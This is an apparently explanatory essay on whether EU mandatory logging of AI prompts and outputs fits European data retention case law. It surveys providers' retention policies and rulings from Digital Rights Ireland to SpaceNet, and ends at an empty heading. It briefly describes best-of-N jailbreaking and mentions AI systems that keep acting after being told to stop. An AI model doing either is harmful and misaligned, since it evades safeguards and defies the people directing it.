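# Can mandatory logging of AI prompts and outputs survive European data retention case law?

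## What is an inference log, and who might be made to keep one?

Mandatory AI logging is a legal duty on companies to keep records of what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer or do. Its supporters want investigators to be able to use these records to find out what happened when something goes wrong. Since 2014, European courts have struck down or narrowed a series of laws that made telecom companies keep records about all their customers, mostly of who contacted whom, when and from where. Whether the same limits apply to an AI logging law depends largely on what the records contain, who holds them and what they are for.

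An *inference log* is a stored record of one use of an AI system. Engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model on an input to get an output.

### What a record holds

The table shows two invented records. In one, a tenant asks a chatbot to write a letter. In the other, a furniture shop employee gives a task to an *agent*, an AI system that acts through software tools such as a mailbox or a browser.

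| Kind | Field | Chatbot request | Agent that sends an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account | User 48213, free plan | Employee 77, through the shop's business account |
| Metadata | Time | 12 November 2026, 21:14:09 | 12 November 2026, 14:02:03 |
| Metadata | IP address and device | 203.0.113.24, Android phone | 198.51.100.7, office laptop |
| Metadata | Model version | Model 4.1 | Model 4.1, agent mode |
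| Content | Prompt | "My landlord has kept my deposit. Write him a firm letter." | "Ask Orsini Timber to move Thursday's delivery to Monday." |
| Content | Files read | The tenant's lease | Three earlier emails from the supplier |
| Content | Output | Full text of the letter | Full text of the email, plus a short confirmation to the employee |
| Safety scores | Classifier results | Fraud 0.02, harassment 0.11 | Fraud 0.04, stolen account 0.07 |
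| Actions | Tools used | None | 14:02:11, searched mailbox; 14:02:19, sent email to Orsini Timber |

*Content* is what the user entered and the system produced, including uploaded files and the text of an agent's actions. *Metadata* is data about the use of the system, excluding content. The account is strictly also metadata, but it has its own row because a log without it can still show what a system did.

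Real logs can also hold voice recordings, rough location and facts about the user saved by a chatbot's memory feature, according to the law professor Christakis (2026) in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* An agent usually calls the model many times during one task, so a single instruction can produce many records.

Some log fields are hard to classify as either content or metadata. A classifier automatically scores text for signs of problems such as fraud or violence, and OpenAI describes the results as metadata derived from customer content. But a high score for self-harm still reveals something about what a person wrote, even after the company has deleted the text. The agent's email also contains both kinds of data, since its recipient and time are similar to a phone company's call records, while its text is clearly content.

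### What compulsory logs are for

Some proposals for compulsory logging are meant to provide accountability for a system's own behaviour. If the agent in the table had cancelled the delivery instead of moving it, an investigator would want the model version, the instruction, the files and the list of actions, but would often not need the employee's name. Other proposals are meant to help investigate misuse by users, such as fraud or a cyberattack. In those cases the account and the IP address matter most, because the investigator has to find a person.

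Anthropic and OpenAI say they already keep logs because their models could be misused or could misbehave on their own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* cites both risks in its strongest models, calling the second "autonomous misbehavior". OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. The two aims need separate treatment in law because European courts weigh a retention duty against the purpose the legislature gives for it.

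### Who holds the log

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models. When people use a developer's own chatbot, the developer also runs their accounts, so it holds their identities alongside their prompts and outputs.

Many people reach a model through another business. A bank that offers its customers an assistant may send their questions to a developer's model through an API, which lets one program call another. The developer may see only the bank's account and the text, although the bank knows who its customers are. The bank can also keep its own log. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a feature, off by default, that writes requests and responses to a database table for the business.

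The last candidate that could be required to keep a log is the cloud host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out access to other companies' models, which they run on their own servers. They also watch for abuse. Microsoft, for example, analyses prompts and outputs for harmful content and patterns of misuse, though certain large customers may apply to modify this monitoring.

Which company holds the prompts and outputs of a hosted model has changed within the past year. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, had to let Anthropic hold their prompts and outputs for 30 days, as InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With every earlier model, the data had stayed with Amazon. Anthropic's *API and data retention* now states that data from Bedrock and Google Cloud stays in the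 cloud company's environment, but Google still tells customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 that they must enable sharing with Anthropic. A legislator imposing a logging duty on "the provider" would first have to decide which of these companies that is.

### Logs by choice, by law and by court order

Most inference logs exist because a company chooses to keep them. OpenAI, for instance, logs all use of its API by default to enforce its usage policies, and it could shorten the retention period or stop logging.

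A law can make keeping logs mandatory, as the EU's AI Act already does for some high-risk systems. Other laws have this effect indirectly. US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags, even for customers whose contracts otherwise rule out storage.

A court can also forbid a company to delete data it already holds. Such a *preservation order*, which European judges call "expedited retention" and others call a "quick freeze", normally covers specified data. A US court issued a very wide one in 2025, in a lawsuit by The New York Times. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company had to keep existing and future consumer ChatGPT conversations and API content that it would otherwise have deleted within 30 days. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI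 no longer has to keep any conversation from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but it still stores a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had stored none of their data.

### How long companies keep logs now

The companies publish their retention periods in help pages and terms of service. The consumer documents are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The main business documents, besides the pages already named, are Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* from AWS, Amazon's cloud arm.

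| Company | Service | Ordinary period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days. Longer for security or legal duties |
| Anthropic | Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats: text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7. With the user's permission for training: up to 5 years, de-identified |
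| Google | Gemini app | 18 months by default; the user may choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Temporary chats, or saving switched off: 72 hours. Chats read by human reviewers: up to 3 years |
| OpenAI | API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic | Claude API | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats: text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Google | Gemini API | 55 days | |
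| Google | Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse log unless a classifier flags something | Flagged prompts: up to 90 days |
| Google | Google Cloud, advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Some customers can obtain zero retention |
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1: all traffic, up to 30 days | Most OpenAI models: flagged traffic only, up to 30 days |

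The companies usually keep business traffic for thirty days, a period they chose themselves. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for about two years. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user has deleted the original. The companies also generally reserve the right to keep data longer where the law requires it, so a new retention law could override the periods in the table without any change to these policies.

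### Zero data retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want the provider to keep no log. Under a *zero data retention* contract, as Anthropic defines it, the provider does not store the customer's prompts or responses after returning the answer. It holds the text in working memory and does not write it to disk.

More capable models put these contracts in doubt in 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced a minimum retention period of 30 days from 9 June for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. The company argues that some attacks show up only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through, and a checker that examines each request separately and keeps no record may miss the pattern. The rule now covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos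 5.2, both released in November. On Bedrock, AWS blocks requests to any model that requires retention if the customer has set its account to zero retention.

OpenAI, by contrast, promised on 19 August 2026 to keep offering zero retention for its frontier models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Its automated checks look for patterns across related requests, while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of an alert but not the text that triggered it.

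Anthropic followed at the start of September with a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from the autumn. Anthropic runs the automated monitoring, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, and alerts go to the customer's staff. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can for a limited time use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention in their internal business applications.

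In December 2026, customers can still get zero data retention for the most capable models, but they need approval, and Anthropic treats it as a stopgap. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers for particular models. When a Google Cloud customer requests zero retention for OpenAI's flagship models, Google passes the request to OpenAI for a decision.

Even under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, and Google still records token counts (a measure of text length) and response times. The term "zero retention" is also starting to be used more loosely. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a restricted Google model, Google may log prompts and responses for 30 days. It still counts this as meeting zero-retention standards for customers with a master agreement, reasoning that the logs sit in the customer's environment and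 Google's staff do not review them. A law that required a log of every prompt would end zero retention in the strict sense. The looser version, in which the customer holds the logs, could perhaps continue if the law allowed the customer to be the one who keeps them.

### The courts and the laws they apply

The *EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* (the Charter) is the European Union's bill of rights. Articles 7, 8 and 11 protect private life, personal data and freedom of expression. Article 52(1) allows a limit on these rights only if it is provided for by law, leaves the essence of the right intact and goes no further than a legitimate aim requires.

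The *Court of Justice of the European Union* (CJEU), in Luxembourg, interprets EU law for national courts and can annul EU legislation that breaches the Charter. The *European Court of Human Rights* (ECtHR), a non-EU court in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 states, and mostly hears individuals' complaints against those states.

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. It lets EU member states make exceptions, including duties to retain data, for purposes such as national security and fighting crime, if the exceptions are necessary and proportionate.

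The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs almost all handling of personal data by companies. It distinguishes the *controller*, who decides why and how to use the data, from the *processor*, who acts on the controller's instructions. Christakis explains in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that the developer of a consumer chatbot is normally a controller, while its outside vendors, such as cloud companies and human-review firms, are typically processors. Anthropic, however, describes itself as the processor for its business API.

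The GDPR also requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Google relies on "legitimate interests" when it uses personal data to detect abuse and security threats in the Gemini app. This ground obliges a company to weigh its own reasons against the rights of its users. A compulsory log would rest on a different ground, legal obligation. The legislature would then have to do the weighing instead of the company, and the courts could review the result.

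## What have European courts decided about compulsory data retention?

Since 2014, European courts have reviewed legislatures' decisions to require the retention of phone and internet records. The CJEU developed its test in eight judgments over eight years, all concerning metadata and customers' identities. It did not approve a duty to keep content in any of them.

### The directive that the Court struck down

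The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required every EU country to make phone and internet companies keep records about their customers, so that the data would be available when police investigated serious crime. For each phone call, answered or not, the company had to keep both numbers, the subscribers' names and addresses, the date, time and length of the call and, for a mobile phone, the radio cell in which the call began. For internet access and email, the required data included IP addresses, user IDs and login and logout times. Each country chose how long companies had to keep the data, between six months and two years. The directive excluded the content of communications, including the information people looked up online.

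Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the Irish rules in Dublin as the owner of a mobile phone. In Austria, the regional government of Carinthia and more than 11,000 people brought similar cases. Both national courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the directive was valid. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court ruled that it was not.

The Court accepted much of the governments' case, agreeing that fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim and that phone records help investigators. Two of the Austrian applicants and the Portuguese government had objected that criminals could switch to anonymous channels. The Court replied that this made retention less effective but not unsuitable. It also found that the directive left the essence of privacy intact because it excluded the content of communications. AI prompts are content, which is one reason why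 mandatory logging of them may be harder to justify.

The directive failed the strict necessity test mainly because it was too broad. It covered every subscriber, all the common means of communication and all traffic data, so it affected practically the entire European population, including people without even a remote link to any crime. It made no exception for communications under professional secrecy, such as a client's calls to a lawyer. It also did not limit retention to data from a particular period, area or group of people likely to be involved in serious crime.

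The rules on access were also loose. The directive left each country to define "serious crime" and to decide which officials could see the data and on what conditions. No judge or independent body had to approve a request beforehand. The six-month minimum applied to every category of data, regardless of how useful it was, and countries needed no objective grounds for choosing a longer period. Companies could consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data. The directive did not ensure that they irreversibly destroyed the data when the retention period ended, and it let them store it outside the EU, where an independent European authority could not fully supervise them.

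After this judgment, a government could still hope that a blanket retention duty would be lawful if the legislature added judicial oversight, shorter retention periods and better security.

### From a list of faults to a general rule

In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), a case about Swedish and British laws, the CJEU held that the ePrivacy Directive rules out national laws that impose blanket retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. Countries may still order targeted retention to fight serious crime. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the conditions. The law must limit the categories of data, the means of communication, the people concerned and the retention period. Providers must keep the data inside the EU and destroy it irreversibly when the period ends. Police need approval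 from a court or an independent body before they access the data, and the authorities must inform the people affected once this can no longer harm the investigation.

In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police wanted to identify the owners of SIM cards activated in a stolen phone. The CJEU held that only a serious interference with privacy has to be justified by a serious crime. A name and address alone reveal little about a person's life, so police may obtain them when investigating any criminal offence.

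### National security and the reach of EU law

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so nine governments argued that the ePrivacy Directive did not apply to national security laws. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) rejected this argument in two judgments on 6 October 2020, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net I*.

According to Tzanou and Karyda's *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net* (2022), the Court held that EU law applies when a law makes a telecom company keep data or hand it over, whatever the purpose. Only the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights apply when a state's own agencies collect the data without compelling a company to help. Tzanou and Karyda find the result sound but poorly explained, because the Court strained to reconcile the ruling with a 2006 judgment on airline passenger records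 instead of admitting that it had changed its mind.

*Privacy International* concerned a British law under which the intelligence agencies GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 obtained communications metadata in bulk from telecom companies. The CJEU held that a state may not make companies hand over such data in bulk, even for national security. But in *La Quadrature du Net I*, which concerned French and Belgian laws, it accepted that a state facing a serious threat to national security may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time.

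### Why storage counts even if nobody looks

The reasoning behind that result is in paragraphs 115 to 119 and 130 to 141 of *La Quadrature du Net I*. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) repeated most of it in *Garda Síochána*, an Irish case.

The ePrivacy Directive bans anyone other than the users from storing a communication or its traffic data without the users' consent, unless a law makes a justified exception. A company must erase or anonymise traffic data once it no longer needs the data to transmit the communication or to collect payment. A retention law therefore takes away some of the customer's protection as soon as the data is stored. According to the Court, this is true even if the information is not sensitive, the customer suffers no inconvenience and nobody ever uses the data.

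The Court had practical reasons for setting limits at such an early stage. In its view, traffic and location data can expose a person's daily habits, movements, friendships, health and political opinions, and the resulting profile is no less sensitive than the content of communications. Metadata reveals most when it is combined. An observer could learn a good deal about someone from a month of calls to a cancer clinic, a hospice and a solicitor, without hearing any of them. People who know that companies keep these records may also communicate less freely, which affects freedom of expression under Article 11 of the Charter. Keeping a large store of data also creates a risk that someone will abuse it or break into it.

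Retention and access are therefore separate interferences, and a government must justify each. Suppose a law let police open phone records only with a warrant and only in murder cases. Those limits would protect customers against unjustified searches, but the government would still have to justify making the company store millions of people's records that no investigator would ever need.

### How the aim must match the intrusion

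Once the Court has found an interference, it assesses whether the law's aim is important enough to justify an interference that serious. A retention law must set clear and binding rules, with safeguards against abuse. It must also use objective criteria that connect the data with the aim. If the aim is to fight serious crime, the data must be capable of helping to prevent, detect or prosecute serious offences.

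The Court ranks the aims that can justify an interference, with national security at the top. It defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. Fighting serious crime and preventing serious threats to public security come next and can justify serious interferences such as targeted retention. Fighting ordinary crime can justify only interferences that are not serious.

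The case law distinguishes terrorism from murder mainly by how the threat arises. A government must point to concrete circumstances showing that a threat to national security is genuine and present, or at least foreseeable, and it may renew its order only while the threat persists. The risk of serious crime, however, is permanent, so a blanket duty based on it would have no natural end. Storage would become the rule, although the ePrivacy Directive makes it the exception.

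At the hearing in *Garda Síochána*, the European Commission proposed treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The Court of Justice refused because this would create an intermediate category that the hierarchy does not contain. Denmark argued that if companies already held everyone's data because of a terrorist threat, police should be able to use it against serious crime. The Court rejected this argument too. Authorities may use retained data only for the aim that justified keeping it, or for a more important one. Otherwise, whether police could use phone records to solve a murder would depend on whether their country happened to face a terrorist threat at the time.

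The table sets out what the CJEU allowed in *La Quadrature du Net I* and confirmed in *Garda Síochána*.

| Data | About whom | For which aim | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Everyone | National security only | A serious threat that is genuine and present, or foreseeable. An order limited in time but renewable. Binding review by a court or independent body |
| Traffic and location data | People or places selected by objective, non-discriminatory criteria | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | A period no longer than strictly necessary, but renewable |
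| IP addresses of the source of a connection | Everyone | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | A period no longer than strictly necessary. Strict conditions on use |
| Civil identity, such as name and address | Everyone | Crime in general, and any more important aim | Clear rules and protection against abuse. No set time limit |
| Traffic and location data that a provider already holds (preservation order) | Suspects, victims, their contacts, or people in a relevant place | Serious crime, national security | A decision open to effective judicial review. A specified period |

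A country may combine these measures. For example, it could register the identity of everyone who buys a prepaid SIM card, keep IP addresses for a limited time, and keep call records only from particular places.

The Court called blanket retention of IP addresses a serious interference because they can reveal what a person does online. It still allowed the practice because an IP address may be the only way to identify the offender in some online offences, including the sharing of child abuse images. In *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024), it extended this to ordinary crime, if there is watertight separation between the addresses and other data.

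*La Quadrature du Net I* also dealt with software that screens everyone's traffic and location data for suspicious patterns. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, the Court permits this automated analysis only when there is a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security. A system that scans everyone's data may therefore still be intrusive even if it stores little of it.

### Who may open the records

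The access rules took their present form in *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case in which the public prosecutor's office had authorised police access to phone data. The CJEU held that a prosecutor cannot do this, because someone who directs an investigation and may later bring the charge is not neutral between the investigation and the person whose privacy is at stake. Only a court, or an independent administrative body that takes no part in the case, can authorise access.

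The authorities must submit a reasoned request, and the reviewer must decide on it before they see the data. In urgent cases the review may come shortly afterwards, but a later review cannot generally replace a prior one because it cannot prevent an unnecessary search. In criminal cases the authorities may normally obtain data only about people they suspect of involvement in a serious crime. They may obtain other people's data in special situations, for example when terrorism threatens vital interests and there is objective evidence that the data would help.

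Ireland's system failed this test in *Garda Síochána* because a police officer handled requests centrally, with help from a police unit that had some autonomy, and a court could review the decisions only afterwards.

### Why short periods and strict access did not save blanket retention

*Garda Síochána* arose from a murder case. SCL's *Blanket retention of traffic and location data for investigation of crime unlawful* (2022) recounts that an Irish court sentenced a man known in the proceedings as GD to life imprisonment in 2015, and that he appealed, partly by contesting the prosecution's use of his phone data. The Irish Supreme Court told the CJEU that, on the evidence before it, only blanket retention allowed the police to combat serious crime effectively. It asked whether a law requiring blanket retention could stand if such retention was essential and the rules on access were strict.

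The Court of Justice answered that full compliance with the access rules cannot limit or remedy the interference caused by storing everyone's data. Neither the importance of solving crimes nor states' duty under the Charter to protect people, especially children, against violence and abuse can justify keeping data on practically the whole population when most of it has no link, even an indirect one, with a crime.

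Germany's legislature had tried to learn from the earlier judgments when it wrote the law at issue in *SpaceNet* (2022). Companies had to keep location data for four weeks and other connection data for ten weeks, compared with six months to two years under the old directive. They could not keep content, addresses of visited websites or email data, and the law excluded the lines of certain social and church organisations. Authorities could use most of the data only against particularly serious offences or specific dangers to life, physical safety, freedom or the state. Germany's Federal Administrative Court thought these limits considerably reduced the risk of anyone compiling a full profile of a customer, according to the text of the *SpaceNet* judgment on Lexploria, a legal database.

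The CJEU still found the law incompatible with EU law. The seriousness of an interference depends on what the whole set of data could reveal, and a few weeks of calls and locations can already give a precise picture of a person's life. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the Court treated the German access rules just as it had treated the Irish ones, finding that they could neither limit nor remedy the interference caused by retention. The ruling had little practical effect because the German rules had been on hold since 2017, according to eucrim's *German Rules on Data Retention Not in Line with EU Law*.

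*SpaceNet* answers the question the first judgment had left open. A blanket duty to keep traffic and location data to fight crime is unlawful even if the legislature fixes everything else about it. Four weeks is also slightly less than the 30 days for which AI developers usually keep business traffic, so if the same rules governed a compulsory log of similar length, its short duration alone would not make it lawful.

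### The court in Strasbourg

The ECtHR developed its approach in cases about secret surveillance, and it puts more weight on safeguards than on fixed categories of data. *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception, in which an intelligence agency taps cables and stores large volumes of traffic, including content. The ECtHR accepted that a state may run such a system but required safeguards at every stage, beginning with authorisation by a body independent of the government. It found that the United Kingdom had breached the right to private life, partly because a minister had approved the warrants.

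The German court in *SpaceNet* had cited the ECtHR's tolerance of bulk interception as a reason for leniency, but the CJEU was not persuaded. The two European courts are closer on retention by phone companies, a development Mildebrath and González Vidal trace through several cases. In *Breyer v Germany*, the ECtHR allowed a duty to keep limited subscriber details because they reveal little, much as the CJEU had reasoned in *Ministerio Fiscal*. In *Ekimdzhiev v Bulgaria*, the ECtHR held that general retention of communications data needs safeguards equivalent to those for secret surveillance.

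*Škoberne v Slovenia* (2024) applied that standard to storage itself. A Slovenian court had convicted the applicant, a former judge, of taking bribes, partly on the basis of phone data that companies had kept under a blanket duty. The ECtHR said that a surveillance law must define the offences and the categories of people concerned, limit the duration, and regulate how officials examine, share and erase the data. It found a violation because Slovenian law had not confined retention to what was necessary. Because the storage was unlawful, the authorities' later access to the data was also unlawful.

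The ECtHR has no equivalent of the table above, and it would probably be more open than the CJEU to a blanket duty with strong safeguards. But an EU country's retention law has to satisfy both courts, so in practice the stricter rule applies.

### Is the case law workable?

Peter Charleton, an Irish Supreme Court judge writing in a personal capacity, is one of the harshest critics of these judgments. In *EU Data Nullification* (2025), he and O'Connor argue that the CJEU protects an abstract right at the expense of concrete ones. They consider "surveillance" the wrong word for data that phone companies collect to bill customers and that may then sit on magnetic tape, unintelligible without specialised processing. In their view, the judgments cause real losses of evidence in murder, kidnapping and trafficking cases, and of clues in searches for missing people. They also find no convincing principle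 behind the Court's balancing, and think that each new exception weakens the rule.

Several governments make a more practical complaint. Estonia has argued that the Court's criteria for targeted retention are impractical and do not meet the needs of law enforcement. Slovakia has said that the case law gives privacy too much weight and neglects victims' rights. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for police and judicial cooperation, warned in 2025 that companies routinely delete traffic data before authorities request it.

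The Court of Justice answered the main objection in *Garda Síochána*, where Ireland and France argued that the alternatives to blanket retention do not work. The Court said that the Irish Supreme Court, which had referred the case, had understood those alternatives too narrowly. Targeted retention does not require police to know in advance who will commit a crime or where. A country may target people with earlier convictions for serious crimes and a high risk of reoffending, areas with a high average crime rate, or busy and strategic places such as airports, stations and tollbooths. It may also use other objective criteria, as long as they do not reintroduce blanket retention. Difficulty in writing such criteria does not justify keeping everyone's data.

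Preservation orders are also broader than critics often suggest. Police may ask for one at the first stage of an investigation, before they have a suspect. The order can cover the data of the victim, the victim's contacts, and everyone in the area of the crime. The Court expressly included a missing person's data, which answers part of Charleton and O'Connor's point about missing people.

Criminal courts can still use some data that a company kept in breach of EU law. According to Wiggin's account of the 2020 rulings, national law decides whether such data is admissible, and a court must disregard it only where the suspect cannot comment on it effectively. The Irish Supreme Court dismissed GD's appeal in 2024.

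The reply is weaker for future investigations, because nobody can freeze data that a company has already deleted. If police find a victim's body a year after a murder, in a place that no authority had targeted for retention, the call records will probably be gone. The Court accepts that some crimes will be harder to solve, but holds that this cannot justify keeping the data of practically everyone.

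Charleton and O'Connor's remark about billing is a partly valid objection to *SpaceNet*. Customers in the EU have on average three months to contest an invoice, so a company may have a business reason to keep some call records for longer than the ten weeks the German law required. But location data has little business value and companies keep it for much shorter periods, so a duty to keep it creates a store of data that would not otherwise exist.

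The criticism is only partly fair when applied to IP addresses. The Court allowed blanket retention of them partly because an address may be the only lead to an offender, and the same may be true of a call record in other investigations. But the Court also reasoned in *La Quadrature du Net I* that the IP address of the source of a connection, kept by itself, is less sensitive than other traffic data because, unlike a call record, it does not show whom the user was in contact with.

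Mildebrath and González Vidal report that most member states still have some form of retention law, and that many of these laws do not meet the Court's requirements on targeting. One country bases its retention duties on areas with high crime rates, so a geographic system can at least be enacted. A few have introduced preservation orders. France continues to justify broad retention by citing a terrorist threat that its prosecutor general has documented every year since 1994. If a threat can last for more than thirty years, the time limit on national security orders may do little to restrain a determined government.

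Privacy advocates draw the opposite lesson from the same judgments. Tzanou and Karyda think both European courts are gradually making bulk surveillance legitimate again. An analysis on the site of the civil liberties group Statewatch calls *La Quadrature du Net I* a major step back, made up more of political compromises than of judicial decisions. The categories do leave governments plenty of room. A measure that covers every airport, station and tollbooth counts as targeted, although it records many people whom nobody suspects of anything.

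The political debate has since moved to a possible new EU retention law, which the Commission began preparing in 2025 following advice from an expert group on access to data for law enforcement. The group recommended duties for present and future "data handlers", including service providers of any kind that could supply electronic evidence. This wording is broad enough to include a company that runs a chatbot. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, opposes any new retention law and wants the Commission to take countries to court over their existing ones. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, would welcome common rules that comply with the case law, but warned that a duty on all data handlers could amount to mass surveillance in practice.

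## Does the telecom case law apply to AI services?

Most of the judgments described so far interpret the ePrivacy Directive, whose confidentiality rules protect users of *electronic communications services* such as phone networks. A chatbot is probably not such a service, but the same limits may still apply to it, because the CJEU has applied them to other online companies under the GDPR, which covers almost any AI service that handles personal data in Europe.

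### Is a chatbot an electronic communications service?

Until December 2020, the answer depended on whether a service consisted wholly or mainly in conveying signals over a network. The CJEU applied this test twice in June 2019. *Skype Communications* concerned SkypeOut, a paid feature for calling ordinary phone numbers from a computer. The Court held that SkypeOut was an electronic communications service because Skype had contracts with the telecom companies that carried the calls and was responsible to its customers for the service. In *Google*, Germany's network regulator argued that Gmail was also an electronic communications service. The Court held that it was not, because internet access providers and network operators did most of the carrying, even though Google's servers split emails into data packets and put them on the internet.

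A chatbot fits this test even less well than Gmail does. The user's internet provider carries the prompt to a data centre, where the developer computes an answer. The same is true of an API. A paid voice assistant that could call ordinary phone numbers under the AI company's own contracts with carriers would be more like SkypeOut.

Since December 2020, the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, has also counted *interpersonal communications services* as electronic communications services, regardless of who carries the signals. Such a service must allow a "direct interpersonal and interactive exchange of information" between a finite number of people, and those people must choose who receives the message. The Code's preamble includes email, and therefore Gmail, along with messaging and group chats, but excludes websites and exchanges between machines.

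A conversation with a chatbot is interactive and looks like messaging, but no second person receives the message. The best argument for including chatbots rests on a sentence in the preamble that covers communications involving companies if a human takes part on at least one side. On that view, a tenant who asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord is exchanging messages with its developer. But the sentence seems to concern who may communicate through a provider's channel, whereas a developer that answers a prompt is itself one of the parties communicating. The CJEU does not appear to have decided the question.

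| Service | Electronic communications service? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in its own app | Probably not | No second person receives the message |
| Model reached through an API | Probably not | Two companies' computers exchange data |
| Private chat with an assistant inside a messaging app | Unclear | The app is one, but the assistant is not a person |
| Assistant in a group chat | Yes, for the group's messages | People are also writing to each other |
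| Agent that sends an email | Yes for the email service, probably not for the agent | The email provider delivers the message |

The ePrivacy Directive could apply directly to services that combine messaging with an AI assistant. Suppose four friends are planning a trip in a group chat and ask the app's assistant to suggest a hotel. The assistant may need to read the last twenty messages to understand the question. If a law required the operator to log everything the assistant read, it would force the operator to store messages between people, which the directive protects.

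Agents raise a similar problem. When the furniture shop's agent emails a supplier, the email provider and the agent's developer may both have a record of the recipient and the time. The ePrivacy Directive prevents a government from making the email provider keep such records about all its customers in order to fight crime. It would be odd if the government could make the agent's developer keep the same records.

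The directive may not survive in its present form. In late 2025, heise online's *Data Retention* reported that the EU planned to abolish it and move parts of it into other laws. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their position on simplifying data protection and privacy rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### The ruling on hosting providers

The Court dealt with companies outside the ePrivacy Directive in paragraphs 193 to 212 of *La Quadrature du Net I*. French law required internet access providers and hosting providers (which store websites, posts or files for other people) to keep data that could identify anyone who had helped to create online content. A decree set the period at one year. The referring French court thought that the E-Commerce Directive governed these services and did not, in principle, prohibit requiring them to keep this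 data.

The CJEU replied that the E-Commerce Directive leaves data protection to other laws. It explained in paragraphs 201 and 202 that a court must assess the French duty under either the ePrivacy Directive or the GDPR, depending on the service. It then turned to Article 23 of the GDPR, which lets a legislature restrict data protection rights for certain aims if the restriction respects the essence of fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate.

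According to the Court, Article 23 cannot allow member states to disregard the Charter, which permits limits on data protection only where they are strictly necessary. The Court's findings about telecom companies therefore apply to Article 23 with the necessary changes (*mutatis mutandis*). The Court concluded that a national law may not impose blanket retention of personal data on hosting providers.

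### How far does that ruling reach?

The Court's reasoning about hosts relied on Article 23 of the GDPR and the Charter, which apply to restrictions on data protection rights whatever kind of company has to carry them out. The reasoning therefore does not depend on whether an AI company is a host, which a government that wanted AI logs could dispute. EU law defines hosting as storing information that a user supplies, at the user's request. Saved chats and uploaded files fit this description fairly well. Outputs fit it badly because the developer's model produces them, and an API with zero data retention stores nothing for the customer.

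A better argument is that a logging duty need not be a restriction under Article 23. The GDPR separately allows a company to process data when a law obliges it to, if that law serves a public interest and is proportionate. Many such laws cover everyone. EU money-laundering rules make banks keep every customer's identity documents and transaction records for five years after the customer leaves, and in 2019 the CJEU held that employers must have a system for recording each worker's daily hours.

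These examples show that the GDPR allows some compulsory records about people who are not suspected of anything. The proportionality test still applies, though, and a timesheet reveals much less than a year of questions to a chatbot. The banking rule is the more useful precedent for a government that wants to require logging, because payments can also reveal a lot. But a bank needs most of its transaction records to run the account, while an AI company can often delete a prompt after answering it.

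The phrase *mutatis mutandis* also allows the case law to apply somewhat differently to AI services. In the telecom cases, the Court relied partly on the ePrivacy Directive's general ban on storing traffic data. The GDPR has no equivalent ban on storage by a company that is itself a party to the exchange. It requires the company to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose, which is a looser limit.

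The Court's other reasons, such as the effect of storage on privacy and free speech, extend more easily to AI services because they apply whichever law covers the company. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court struck down the 2006 directive under the Charter alone, so the strict necessity test does not depend on the ePrivacy Directive. Arguing that a particular log is less intrusive than phone records would therefore serve a government better than arguing that the test does not apply.

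### A longer list of permitted aims

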